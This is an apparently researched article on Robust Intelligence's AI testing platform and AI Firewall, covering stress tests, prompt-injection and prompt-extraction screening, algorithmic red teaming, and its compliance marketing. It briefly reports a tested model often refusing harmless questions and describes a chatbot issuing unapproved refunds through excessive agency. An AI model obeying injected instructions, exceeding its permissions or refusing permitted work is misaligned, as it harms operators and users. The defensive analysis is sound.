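# Robust Intelligence's AI validation platform and AI Firewall

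## Testing and screening predictive models, 2019 to 2022

Robust Intelligence was a San Francisco software company whose two main products were a platform for testing AI models, first called Robust Intelligence Model Engine (RIME), and the AI Firewall, which screened the data reaching those models. Yaron Singer, a professor of computer science and applied mathematics at Harvard, founded the company in 2019 with Kojin Oshiba, who had taken Singer's graduate seminar as an undergraduate. Singer had worked at Google Research and Oshiba as a machine learning engineer at QuantCo, according to Robust Intelligence's *We instill integrity in AI-based decision making*. Cisco, the networking company, bought the firm in 2024. Most of the public record on both products comes from Robust Intelligence, its investor Sequoia Capital, or Cisco.

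Until 2023 the company worked on predictive models, which take in data and return a label, a score or a number, such as the chance that a payment is fraudulent. Generative models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, produce text, images or other content in answer to a prompt. *Understanding AI Vulnerabilities*, a Harvard Magazine article by Olivia Farrar, who worked at the company in 2021 and 2022, compares how the two fail: a spam filter may misclassify an email, while an attacker may manipulate a generative system into producing harmful or sensitive text.

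### Why a high score was not enough

According to Warner's profile *A Robust Safeguard for Generative AI*, published by Sequoia, Singer encountered the problem as a doctoral student at Berkeley. Singer had started a company that used machine learning to calculate how much to pay people for posting advertisements on social media, but the system kept returning wrong answers. Singer explains the cause using a route planner as an example. A model predicts how long each stretch of road will take, and an algorithm then uses those times to look for the fastest route. The algorithm treats the predictions as exact, but they never are, so the route it picks may not be the fastest.

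Data scientists usually judge a model by its accuracy on clean test data held back from training. Robust Intelligence's *Is your AI model ready for production?* (2021) gave several reasons to distrust that figure. Accuracy is an average, so it can hide a group of customers for whom the model is consistently wrong. A bug in the surrounding system, which checks, converts and stores data, can corrupt the model's input. Engineers elsewhere in a business may send data in a format the model's builders didn't expect, and outsiders may design inputs to fool the model. The product documentation added data drift, a change over time in the data a model receives compared with its training data, which can degrade the model's performance even if nobody has altered the model.

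The company's most concrete example came from fraud detection. When it announced a $30 million funding round in December 2021, Robust Intelligence described a class of vendors' fraud models that gave entirely different results depending on whether one text field had a capital letter. The capitalization varied because the data came from several sources that wrote the field slightly differently, not because anyone had tampered with it. A test set with uniform capitalization would never have exposed the fault. The company did not name the vendors or put a figure on the losses.

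### The sale to Expedia

The founders first tried to sell the idea in late 2019, when Singer prepared a pilot for JPMorgan Chase. The pilot revealed weaknesses in the bank's predictive models, but an engineer there concluded that the bank did not need such a product. The founders made their first sale in September 2020, to the travel company Expedia, after a cold approach on LinkedIn.

The founders had no product yet, only a realistic mock-up made in Figma, a design program. Expedia's vice president of data science was interested in quality assurance, perhaps more than in security. Many people in the department had doctorates and were strong researchers but had little coding expertise, and the software was meant to find faults in the models they built. Warner writes that Expedia accepted how early the product was because nothing else like it was on the market.

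Expedia supplied enough sample data to try out the technology but too little to get it working at scale, and the founders hoped contract negotiations would go slowly. Three months before delivery, seven of the twelve employees left, discouraged that the company had won only one customer in a year and a half. The remaining five delivered on time.

This account of the company's success comes from an investor, and one detail is hard to reconcile with another report. Global Venturing's *Robust Intelligence grasps 14m*, which covers the company's emergence from stealth with $14 million in early funding, reports that it had 15 staff and 10 clients. The 10 may have included unpaid trials, but neither account makes this clear.

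### How RIME tested a model

RIME ran stress tests, automated checks each for one specific way a model could fail in use. The user first supplied a reference dataset of clean training data and an evaluation dataset of held-out data similar to what the model would meet in use. RIME compared the two to check whether the data had changed and whether the model did worse on the evaluation data.

Users could choose whether to give RIME access to the model itself. Those who did wrote a Python file containing a prediction function, which took an input from RIME and returned the model's output. RIME treated the model as a black box, examining only its inputs and outputs. In the documentation for version 2.0, Robust Intelligence explained that this let the platform work with any modeling framework. RIME could alter an input, pass it through the function and measure how much the output changed.

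Users could run many of the tests without sharing the model. According to Robust Intelligence's *Product Overview* for version 0.17, a file of the model's past predictions was enough for most of them, though RIME then had to estimate the effect of each weakness statistically. RIME could measure performance if it had labels, meaning the correct answers. Without labels, it could check data quality and look for shifts in the data and in any predictions supplied. Users who provided neither a model nor predictions could test only the data.

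One of the tests estimated a model's accuracy on data without known answers. It used the probability that a classifier attaches to each prediction as a measure of confidence. On reference data, where the error rate is known, the test finds the confidence level below which an equal share of predictions falls. Suppose the model is wrong on 3% of the reference data, and 3% of its predictions there have a confidence below 0.6. If 8% of its predictions on new data fall below 0.6, the test estimates its accuracy on that data at 92%. Robust Intelligence's *RIME overview* attributes the method to a published paper. The method depends on confidence matching correctness, so it could miss errors that a model makes with high confidence on unfamiliar data.

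With release v11 the company sorted its tests into four categories, which Robust Intelligence's *RIME v11 Release Note* lists:

- **Abnormal input** tests measured how the model coped with erroneous values, such as an empty string in place of a null value or a number far outside the normal range.
- **Distribution shift** tests measured how far the evaluation data had moved from the reference data, including shifts in the labels and in how much one feature reveals about another.
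- **Model behavior** tests compared the model's performance across slices of the data.
- **Data cleanliness** tests counted common errors, such as duplicate rows.

Robust Intelligence's *AI Stress Tests* illustrates the model behavior category with sample results on transaction data. The model was right on 96.9% of 10,000 transactions. When RIME split them by device type, accuracy was 97.9% on the 7,549 transactions with no device type, 94.6% on the 1,504 from desktop computers and 92.9% on the 947 from mobile devices. RIME raised a medium-severity warning. An abnormal input test on the same data found nine rows with unfamiliar operating system names. When RIME inserted unfamiliar names into a sample of other rows, accuracy stayed at 97.0%, and RIME rated the failure low severity. The company chose this demonstration, so it does not show how often the tests found faults that mattered to a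 customer.

### The severity score

A single run could include hundreds of tests, and users needed to know which failures to fix first. The severity score combined how common a failure was with how much it changed the model's performance or predictions.

In release v11, RIME's abnormal input tests measured a fault's effect using rows in the evaluation data that already contained it and other rows where the tests introduced it. The tests combined the two results into a "model impact" score between 0 and 10.

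An example with invented numbers shows why both quantities matter. A fraud model takes the customer's country as an input, but the country is missing from 200 of the 10,000 payments in an evaluation set. The model is right on 97% of the complete payments and 77% of the incomplete ones, a drop of 20 percentage points. Those 200 customers might be unusual in some other way, so RIME also takes 100 complete payments and removes the country. The number the model gets right falls from 97 to 78, which suggests that the missing value is the main cause of the drop.

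Multiplying the drop by the frequency gives 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.004, or 40 extra errors in the whole set. A second fault, inconsistent capitals in the merchant's name, lowers accuracy by only 2 points on the payments it affects, but it affects 3,000 of them. That gives 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006, or 60 extra errors, so the second fault does more damage overall despite the smaller drop. This calculation illustrates the idea and is not the company's formula.

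Robust Intelligence replaced model impact with separate figures for observed and simulated performance change, according to its *RIME v15 Release Note*. The *RIME v16 Changelog* lists further revisions. The company made the severity thresholds less sensitive and, when combining several test cases, used their average severity instead of the highest. It also added confidence intervals to some tests so that a model would not fail merely because a sample was small. Earlier releases had probably raised too many alarms. Because the scoring changed, customers could not safely compare scores from one release to the next.

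### The predictive firewall

Stress tests could alert a team to missing countries, but payments without a country would still arrive. The first AI Firewall, the predictive firewall, addressed this by checking each data point, such as a payment, before it reached the predictive model.

In release v11, the company offered the firewall on trial as a new mode of RIME. RIME generated the firewall's rules automatically from the weaknesses that stress tests had found. From release v12, each project had one firewall, and the user chose which test run to build it from, according to Robust Intelligence's *RIME v12 Release Note*. In the company's Python software kit, *rime-sdk* on PyPI, the command that creates a firewall also requires the identifier of a stress test run. Each firewall was therefore specific to one model, and a weakness that the tests did not cover would not produce a rule.

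The firewall returned a decision to pass, flag, impute or block each data point, according to Robust Intelligence's *Protecting Your Model with AI Firewall*. Flagging marked the data point as a problem for the team to see, imputing repaired it by filling in a substitute value, and blocking kept it from the model. Robust Intelligence's *RIME v14 Release Note* lists imputing as an addition in that release. Robust Intelligence's *Deploy AI Firewall Realtime* explains that the firewall flagged abnormal data by default, but blocked it if testing had found that the abnormality made the model raise an error. Users could override the default for a given rule and for particular columns of data.

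In the fraud example, each choice has a drawback. If the firewall only flags a payment with no country, the model still scores it badly. Imputing a country gives the model a complete record, but the country is a guess. A blocked payment gets no fraud score, so the bank needs another way to decide on it. The release notes from this period have no figures for how many harmful data points the firewall caught or how many harmless ones it stopped, so a buyer would have had to measure both.

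The first version of the product that Expedia bought in 2020 was probably closer to Robust Intelligence's testing product, although Warner calls it an AI firewall. The company's May 2021 post describes RIME as a way to test models before deployment and does not mention a firewall, and the v11 release note presents the firewall as new.

### How the line-up changed

A stress test before deployment evaluates a model only at that time. For continuous validation, the company's Continuous Testing repeated the same tests on new data after deployment. A monitor on each test recorded an event when the test failed and linked any fall in performance to other tests failing at the same time. If a fraud model's accuracy fell in the week that the number of missing country values tripled, the software would show the user both changes together. The company called this root cause analysis, although the timing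 alone did not show that one change caused the other.

In release v15, Robust Intelligence combined its real-time filter and batch monitoring under the name AI Firewall. The *Product Overview* for version 0.16 still lists two products, stress testing and a firewall that screened single data points and monitored for drift. In version 0.17, Continuous Testing became a third product, and the firewall went back to screening only single data points. Version 0.20 added a fourth product for compliance documents.

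Robust Intelligence's *RIME and machine learning* lists the predictive firewall among the features of the 2.0 beta, but the documentation for the stable 2.0 release names only stress testing and continuous testing. In later documentation, Robust Intelligence renamed continuous testing Scheduled Stress Testing, which users could set to run hourly, daily or weekly.

Robust Intelligence had an "AI Firewall" before 2023. The documentation for version 0.16.14, under Robust Intelligence's *Product Details* (2022), has a 2022 copyright line, and the press had covered the firewall earlier. On December 9, 2021, SiliconANGLE's *Tiger Global leads $30M round for AI reliability startup Robust Intelligence* (2021) described a tool that ran beside a model and alerted its owners to accuracy problems that emerged over time. A day later, Shulman's *The Israeli Harvard professor who raised $30 million from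 Tiger Global* (2021) described a tool that inspected and corrected data before it entered the model. These descriptions match the two functions that version 0.16 combined under the name "AI Firewall". In 2023 the company reused the name for a redesigned product that screened the prompts and responses of generative models.

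## The AI Firewall for generative AI, 2023 to 2024

In January 2023 Robust Intelligence was close to signing a seven-figure, multi-year contract with a large consulting and systems integration firm. Then the firm's managing director for AI phoned Singer. According to Warner, the firm's chief executive had just returned from the World Economic Forum in Davos, where large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, had been the main topic. The chief executive now doubted that tools for predictive models were still relevant. Singer recalls that other customers also paused spending, because they now wanted to pay only for generative AI and did not yet know what they would build with it.

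Singer proposed that Oshiba lead two engineers in building a working firewall for generative models within six weeks. The team would then release a new version every six weeks, each with more test cases and protections. Within six months the whole company was working on the project. Singer met the firewall's first paying customer, a Fortune 100 company, at a Cisco conference. A pilot exposed major vulnerabilities in the customer's system, and the customer extended its contract. Warner does not name the customer or describe the vulnerabilities.

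### When the product became available

On May 4, 2023, Robust Intelligence announced that its platform could test generative models, but did not mention a firewall for them. On May 31, the company's *NeMo Guardrails Early Look* (2023), a review of a toolkit from the chip company Nvidia, invited readers to request a demonstration of the AI Firewall. By June 20, when the company published *Why We Need Risk Assessments for Generative AI* (2023), customers were already using its software to test generative models.

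Robust Intelligence was demonstrating the firewall by the end of May, and sign-up for access was open by October 3, when Robust Intelligence (2023) described a partnership with the database company MongoDB. The product had customers by November 27, when Robust Intelligence (2023) gave installation instructions for "existing AI Firewall customers". Some may have had it much earlier, since the six-week schedule would have produced a prototype around mid-March.

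Robust Intelligence's *Release Notes* show that version 2.2 of the platform deprecated an older programming interface called Firewall. Version 2.3 renamed the interface's functions as continuous testing, and customers had to convert their code before version 2.4.

### One question to a company chatbot

The AI Firewall for generative AI checked the text passing between an application and its model. Robust Intelligence called these checks guardrails, a general term for controls outside a model that use rules or classifiers to test its inputs or outputs.

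Suppose an insurer gives its staff a chatbot that answers from company documents. The chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means it searches a database for passages related to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. A clerk asks how long customers have to report water damage.

The application sends the question to the firewall before the model sees it. Datadog's *Robust Intelligence AI Firewall* lists three checks at this stage:

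- Prompt injection is text that tries to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions in place of its operator's.
- Prompt extraction is an attempt to make the model reveal the instructions its operator gave it.
- Personal data might appear in the question itself, for example if the clerk pastes in a customer's identity number.

Even when a user's question is harmless, an attack could come from the database if someone has planted instructions in a document or web page that the chatbot later retrieves. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Robust Intelligence promised in *Secure your RAG applications* that the firewall would block such text before it reached the model. A partnership with the database company Pinecone, announced in June 2024, added an earlier check. Robust Intelligence said that every upload to the database would start a new security scan.

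The firewall also checks the model's answer for personal data, toxic language and factual inconsistency. To find inconsistencies, it compares the answer with the question and the stored documents. If the insurer's policy gives customers 30 days and the model writes 60, the firewall should flag the answer. Robust Intelligence overstated this check when it claimed that it ensured accuracy, because an answer that repeats an out-of-date policy document will pass.

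The firewall then let the answer through or stopped it. Robust Intelligence's *AI Firewall Tutorial* says customers could also set it to modify an undesired response. The tutorial does not explain how, but the firewall's interface could return the exact words that triggered a rule, so an application might have masked a customer's phone number and kept the rest of the answer.

Robust Intelligence published a Python package for that interface on PyPI, with settings for further rules covering computer code, the language of the text, off-topic requests, references to unknown external sources, and length in tokens (the small units of text that a model processes). Names in the package suggest that the firewall used both text classifiers, which estimate how likely a text is to belong to a category such as toxic language, and YARA rules, which look for fixed patterns and are also used in malware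 analysis. Customers could also define their own types of personal data and set how sensitive a rule should be.

Robust Intelligence sorted the possible failures into four groups. Abuse covered toxicity, bias, violence and malicious code, and privacy covered leaks of personal data or of information about the model. Integrity covered answers that were false, off topic or against the operator's policy. Availability covered requests that overloaded the model or ran up its computing costs, which explains why a firewall would count tokens.

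### Deployment and records

Robust Intelligence said customers could let it run everything in its private cloud, or they could keep the part that handled models and data on their own networks while the company ran the controls. The second option suited a business like the insurer, whose prompts might contain customers' details.

One deployment could protect several applications. *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (2026) explains why buyers might want that. Businesses run chatbots, coding tools and agents in different departments, each with its own model and security. They struggle to apply the same policies to all of them without central controls.

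The company also worked with F5, which sells software for delivering and protecting web applications. Robust Intelligence announced that F5's customers could add the AI Firewall to F5's cloud platform and adjust its settings, such as how much explicit language it allowed. The firewall could send its data to the system a security team already used to collect alerts.

Customers could monitor the firewall through Datadog, a monitoring service. Its dashboard showed the percentage of requests flagged as malicious, the numbers of inputs and outputs flagged, and a chart of the reasons. The underlying data consisted of only two counts, requests checked and rules evaluated, with no individual events. If flagged requests doubled in a day, a customer would see the jump but would need the firewall's own logs to find out who had sent them and whether they were attacks. The MongoDB integration was meant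 to store those logs. Robust Intelligence argued that some attacks, such as attempts to copy a model by questioning it repeatedly, become visible only across many requests.

### How AI Validation set the rules

The dataset comparisons used in the earlier stress tests are hard to apply to a chatbot, because it can receive almost any text and there are often many good answers. In Robust Intelligence's 2023 talk *Testing Generative Models*, Singer cited the enormous range of possible inputs as one reason these models are harder to test.

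To use AI Validation, the redesigned testing product, a customer only had to supply the model's endpoint, the address where it receives requests. The product then carried out algorithmic red teaming. A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. In this case, software generated and refined the attacks, and an AI system judged the model's responses. Robust Intelligence says in *Identify model vulnerabilities with AI Validation* that it sent each model thousands of inputs and tested for more than 150 categories of failure. The company does not say how often the automated judge agreed with human reviewers, so a customer could not tell how many of the reported weaknesses were real.

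Version 2.6 added a test of whether a model would write harmful database commands. The model failed if it produced a command that revealed a database's structure or that created, altered or deleted a table.

In a published assessment from June 2023, Robust Intelligence tested Falcon-7B-instruct, an open model from the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. The model's answers changed when the testers altered only capitalization or special characters, much like the fraud models that had reacted to a capital letter. The model also often declined to answer harmless questions. The company had no particular application to test, so it used typical tasks and the developers' recommended settings. It advised businesses to test a model in the context where they planned to use it.

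Companies were often fine-tuning existing models, which means training them further on their own data. In the Fortune 100 pilot, the team found that fine-tuning exposed the models to new security risks that a developer's tests of the original model would not reveal.

AI Validation used its findings to recommend firewall rules. In an example from the company, a scan found problems with violence, sensitive information, prompt extraction and malicious code, and the software recommended rules against prompt injection, personal data, unknown external sources and toxicity. Customers could also use the generative firewall's standard protections without AI Validation, whereas the earlier predictive firewall could not be created until a stress test had run. Other vendors later linked testing to protection in a similar way. SPLX's *November 2025* (2025), for example, announced a tool that turned red-teaming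 results into firewall policies.

Robust Intelligence also used algorithmic red teaming to generate examples for improving the firewall's detection. This would help against attacks resembling the ones its software generated. But AI Validation would then be a poor test of the firewall, since a filter built with examples from one generator should do well against more attacks from the same generator.

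### Risks outside the products' coverage

Robust Intelligence advertised both products with a table based on the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of common risks from the nonprofit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). According to the table, both products cover four of the ten risks: prompt injection, denial of service, disclosure of sensitive information, and overreliance (trusting a model's output too much). The table marks at least one of the products "not applicable" for each of the other six.

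Supply chain vulnerabilities are one of the six. AI Validation scanned model files for malicious code, so the gap was in the firewall's coverage. The same is probably true of data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the data used to build a model, because the damage is done before the model receives any prompts. The remaining four are insecure output handling, insecure plug-in design, excessive agency and model theft. One layout of the table has two "not applicable" marks beside plug-in design, which suggests neither product addressed it.

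Excessive agency means giving a model more power to act than its job requires. If the insurer allowed its chatbot to issue refunds, an ordinary-looking request could lead to a payment that nobody had approved. A text filter might stop some of these requests, but removing the chatbot's ability to issue refunds is safer. This risk was eighth on the list that Robust Intelligence used. It is third in the 2026 edition, according to *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026), published by Akamai, which sells a competing firewall.

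Robust Intelligence had itself warned, in its May 2023 review of Nvidia's toolkit, that guardrails and firewalls were "no substitute for appropriate security design". It recommended treating a language model as untrusted and giving it no direct link to sensitive information. Many of the RAG systems that the firewall was sold to protect connect a chatbot to customer files, which is hard to reconcile with that advice.

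### "The greatest performance of any guardrail offering"

Robust Intelligence's *Protect your AI applications with AI Firewall®* claimed that the company's methods gave the firewall "the broadest coverage and the greatest performance of any guardrail offering". The page gives no detection rate, false positive rate or comparison with a named competitor, and it promises low latency without giving a figure. The F5, MongoDB and Datadog material doesn't include these numbers either. Rivals used similar language, such as CalypsoAI's *Cyber Resilience* (2025), which promised "unmatched coverage" from a product that addressed 80% of OWASP's list. F5, Robust Intelligence's former partner, has since bought CalypsoAI.

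To judge a filter, a buyer needs both of its error rates. Suppose a company receives 100,000 prompts a day, of which 0.1%, or 100, are malicious. A filter that detects 95% of attacks catches 95 and misses five. If it also wrongly blocks 1% of the 99,900 harmless prompts, it stops 999 of them:

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious prompts | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
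| All prompts | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Fewer than one in eleven blocked prompts is an attack. Raising the detection rate to 99% would catch four more attacks but still block 999 harmless prompts. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would reduce that number to about 100, and roughly half of the blocked prompts would then be attacks.

Overall accuracy would hide the problem. This filter is right about 99.0% of the time, but a filter that blocked nothing would be right 99.9% of the time, because almost every prompt is harmless. The Datadog dashboard would show that the firewall had flagged about 1.1% of requests, but it would not separate the 95 attacks from the 999 harmless prompts flagged by mistake.

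Using several rules makes false positives more common. If five rules each wrongly blocked 1% of harmless prompts, and their mistakes were independent, they would block 4.9% in total, or nearly 4,900 prompts a day. In practice the mistakes would overlap somewhat, so the total would be lower. The sensitivity setting let customers accept more false positives to miss fewer harmful prompts, or the reverse, but they would have had to measure both errors on their own traffic to choose a sensible level.

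### Which AI firewall came first

Cisco credits Robust Intelligence with "the industry's first AI Firewall", and Warner makes the same claim. Whether the claim is true depends on which of the two products they mean.

Robust Intelligence has a good case for being first with an AI firewall for predictive models. Its *The AI Security blog* lists a post from August 19, 2021 about an engineer's work on "The AI Firewall®", almost two years before the rush of products for generative AI. The post shows early use of the name but does not rule out an older product that did the same job under a different name. CalypsoAI, founded in 2018, originally presented itself as the world's first AI security firm, according to SiliconANGLE's *CalypsoAI raises $23M to stop employees sharing sensitive data with generative AI* (2023).

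The case is much weaker for generative models. Nvidia released its NeMo Guardrails toolkit in April 2023. On May 3, AIShield (2023) launched GuArdIan, a security platform for businesses using generative AI. A day later, Arthur (2023), a New York company that monitored AI models, introduced Arthur Shield as "the first firewall for large language models". Robust Intelligence published a post that same day about testing generative models, but it did not mention a firewall for them.

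Arthur Shield did much the same job as the later Robust Intelligence product. Axios (2023) reported that it checked prompts and responses for confidential data, toxic language and likely false answers, and could stop problematic queries. Arthur's chief executive, Adam Wenchel, told VentureBeat that the company's researchers used language models to evaluate the output of other language models. He described Nvidia's guardrails as more of a tool for developers and Shield as a product for organizations that wanted to prevent attacks.

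Companies commonly claimed to be first that year. Credo AI described its GenAI Guardrails as "industry-first", and in September Armilla AI (2023) announced "the first truly intelligent firewall for Generative AI". Arthur announced a firewall for language models almost four weeks before Robust Intelligence publicly offered a demonstration of its own, though Robust Intelligence may have had a private prototype before Arthur's launch.

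## Selling the products as help with AI rules, 2023 to 2026

When Robust Intelligence announced in May 2023 that its platform could test generative models, it also offered customers help with regulation. Legislators in the United States, Britain and the European Union were considering AI laws, and a class action accused the software company Workday of discrimination through its hiring tools. Robust Intelligence offered three aids:

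- **Policy checklists** set out the steps a customer needed to take to follow a framework, such as the NIST AI Risk Management Framework.
- **Mappings** linked the platform's tests to the regulations of particular industries.
- **A model card builder** wrote up test results automatically. A model card is a short document that describes a model and records how it performed. The company's example of a use was New York City's bias audit law.

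The sales argument was that the platform would make new AI rules easier to follow, because the rules call for testing, records and monitoring, and the platform tests models, documents the results and repeats the tests after deployment. How far that holds depends on how much of each rule consists of testing, records and monitoring. An employer's software for scoring job applications is a good test case because the NIST framework, the EU AI Act and the New York law all cover it.

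### The NIST framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its framework on January 26, 2023, after three public workshops and two drafts. Congress had told the agency to write it, but companies are free to ignore it. The framework has four functions, which Robust Intelligence's *A Guide to the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) summarized the same day. For the hiring tool, they might work like this:

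- **Govern** means building a culture of risk management across the organization. The employer decides who answers for the tool and who may switch it off.
- **Map** means establishing the context in which risks arise. The employer works out which jobs the tool covers and what happens to applicants with low scores.
- **Measure** means analyzing and monitoring the risks, with numbers or otherwise. The employer compares how often the tool recommends applicants from different groups.
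- **Manage** means regularly committing resources to the risks found. The employer pays to have the tool corrected, or stops using it.

Robust Intelligence told customers that the best way to adhere to NIST's framework was continuous validation, or repeated automated testing. This was sound advice for the "measure" function but too narrow for the whole framework. Repeated stress tests give the people who manage an AI tool results to act on, but they do little for the "govern" and "map" functions. The company had itself quoted NIST's advice that people with varied expertise and backgrounds should take part in managing AI risk.

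The company followed the guide with a webinar featuring Reva Schwartz, a NIST research scientist. According to Robust Intelligence's *The Importance of AI Risk Management*, Schwartz was a key contributor to the framework and discussed how companies could adopt it. The company's description does not mention any NIST opinion of its product.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding law. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI used in employment (Annex III) and AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I). Most of these duties fall on the provider, the business that develops a system and puts it on the market. An employer that bought a hiring tool would have fewer, separate duties as its user, so the tool's maker had more reason than the employer to buy Robust Intelligence's tests.

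Four duties come closest to what the platform did, and the table applies them to the maker of the hiring tool. The table uses wording from *Article 9* and *Article 72*, both by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, and from the European Commission's *Article 15*. Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* lists technical documentation as a requirement.

| Duty | What the platform could supply | What people still had to do |
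|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9), including tests before sale against metrics and thresholds defined in advance | Test results | Choose the metrics and thresholds, and decide how to reduce the risks |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Model cards | Explain the tool's purpose and design |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15), with accuracy levels declared in the instructions | Accuracy figures and results on abnormal inputs | Decide what level is appropriate, fix weaknesses and secure the training data |
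| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) throughout the system's lifetime | Repeated tests on new data | Get data from employers, judge whether the tool still complies and correct it |

The sales argument has some independent support. *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists robustness test reports and documented error rates as ways to demonstrate compliance with Article 15 of the EU AI Act. But a provider could not safely have used the platform's severity ratings as its Article 9 thresholds, because the scoring changed between releases.

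Most of these duties do not yet apply in December 2026. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and the requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, so the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, postponed these requirements to December 2, 2027 for hiring tools and other Annex III systems, and to August 2, 2028 for Annex I systems.

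Article 72 has not been postponed, but it probably has no practical effect yet because it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying those have been postponed. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by September 2, 2027. A hiring tool already on the market when the new rules start will come under them only if its maker significantly changes the design. The exception is a tool meant for use by public authorities, which must comply by August 2, 2030 even if its design doesn't change.

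Other parts of the Act already apply. Its first bans took effect on February 2, 2025, and companies must support their staff in learning about AI. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. If a general image generator could foreseeably produce such images, its provider needs reasonable safeguards. The European Union gives prompt guardrails and content filters as examples, but they must demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. A product like the AI Firewall is therefore more relevant to this ban than to anything the Act currently requires of hiring tools, although a text filter could stop only some requests and could not inspect the finished image.

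Robust Intelligence covered the EU AI Act mainly in monthly policy roundups, which it began in November 2023. Judging by their titles, none of its blog posts between August 2021 and September 2024 was devoted to the Act. *AI Governance Policy Roundup (February 2024)* reported the Act's approval by ministers and parliamentary committees. *AI Governance Policy Roundup (July 2024)* correctly described a staggered timetable, with the first bans applying six months after the Act entered into force. *AI Governance Policy Roundup (August 2024)* stated that Europe was "now enforcing" the law, although none of the bans had taken effect.

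All three roundups advertised tests that mapped to policies, but none matched a test to an article of the Act. A customer would have needed that detail to see which duties the tests did not cover.

### New York City's bias audit law

Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023, fits the sales argument better because it requires specific numbers. An employer that uses an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates the selection rate, which is the share of applicants selected, for each sex, race and ethnic group, and for combinations of them. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio.

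Robust Intelligence's *Bias audits NYC and beyond*, posted in June 2023, described two tests that produced these figures. One raised an alert if any group's selection rate was below 80% of the highest. The other compared combined groups, such as women of a particular ethnicity. Invented results for 600 applicants show why the second test matters:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
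|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 200 | 60 | 30% | 1.00 |
| White women | 200 | 56 | 28% | 0.93 |
| Black men | 100 | 28 | 28% | 0.93 |
| Black women | 100 | 20 | 20% | 0.67 |

Overall, the tool selects 25.3% of women and 29.3% of men, a ratio of 0.86. It selects 24% of Black applicants and 29% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.83. Both ratios pass the 80% test, but the tool selects Black women at only two-thirds the rate of white men.

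The company called the 80% threshold the "Four-Fifths law" and described it as a regulation. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, described it as a "rule of thumb", according to JD Supra. Selection rates don't show whether a selection test is related to the job and necessary for the business, which is a separate legal question.

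The law also has requirements that testing cannot meet. Robust Intelligence's list included ten days' notice to candidates and an alternative process or accommodation for those who ask. The auditor must not have helped to use, develop or distribute the hiring tool, so an employer could not satisfy the law by running Robust Intelligence's software itself. An outside auditor could have used the software, and the company advised its readers to hire one. In the European Union, the maker of a hiring tool can assess its own product, because the rules for Annex III systems currently provide for outside assessors only for biometric systems.

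Correct arithmetic does not guarantee a useful audit either. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), by the developers of another audit tool, pointed out that Local Law 144 does not specify what data to use, so a company could use records from any place or period. The developers suspected that some published audits relied on data from outside New York. *Auditing Work* (2024), a study based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime.

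Enforcement may now become stricter. The city's comptroller criticized how the responsible department had enforced the law, and the law firm DLA Piper then advised employers not to assume that a vendor-supplied bias audit was compliant (*Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

### Claims of alignment and claims of compliance

Robust Intelligence claimed both that its products supported alignment with AI rules and that they made customers compliant. A product supports alignment if it produces evidence for some of a rule's requirements, but it makes a customer compliant only if the customer then meets all of them.

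Robust Intelligence made its boldest compliance claim before the 2023 offer. Its post *Bias in Hiring, the EEOC, and How RI Can Help* (2022) discussed three US civil rights laws and claimed that RIME "ensures legal compliance". It listed supporting features, including control over a "high-risk AI system" and resilience against "errors, faults or inconsistencies". The latter phrase also appears in Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which the post does not mention. The European Commission had published its draft of the Act in April 2021, and the company probably took the list from material about that draft. The list includes fairness tests, which are relevant to discrimination, but nothing in it could ensure that an employer obeyed the three US laws.

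Robust Intelligence was more careful in May 2023, when it offered checklists for "being compliant or aligning" with frameworks and promised to streamline compliance. In its June post on the New York law, the company again made a stronger claim, presenting its reports as evidence that customers' tools were "compliant with this new NYC law". The reports could show selection rates, but they could not show that an independent auditor had checked them or that candidates had received notice. The company made both kinds of claim in its August 2024 roundup, offering to help customers "ensure compliance" in the introduction and to "streamline" it at the end.

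### Helping to write the standards

In January 2024 the company announced that it had co-authored an update to NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on AI models and defenses against them. Robust Intelligence explained that the previous version covered only predictive models and sorted attacks by whether they targeted availability, integrity or privacy. The update added generative models and a fourth category, abuse. Robust Intelligence used the same four categories for its generative firewall.

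A month later the company became one of more than 200 members of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which NIST, part of the Commerce Department, had set up to support safe AI (Robust Intelligence, 2024). The consortium's work included guidelines for red-teaming generative models, according to the company's February roundup, and Robust Intelligence sold automated red teaming. The company also described itself as a founding member of MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems, and a regular contributor to OWASP's list of risks.

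Standards bodies may have wanted people who knew the attacks. The company's founders had spent years on robust machine learning, and its chief technology officer, Hyrum Anderson, argued that shared terms help people work together in a fast-moving field. The company also had a commercial interest, since official guidance that recommends a kind of product helps the companies that sell it. Its summary of the taxonomy lists real-time detection and input filtering among the defenses against prompt injection, and the company sold both.

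Both readings are plausible and compatible. The summary also recommends defenses outside the company's line of business, such as training the model to behave better, so the taxonomy did more than promote firewalls. But neither announcement mentions a test of the company's own products, and buyers had no reason to treat co-authorship or membership as an endorsement of them.

### Cisco's claims in 2026

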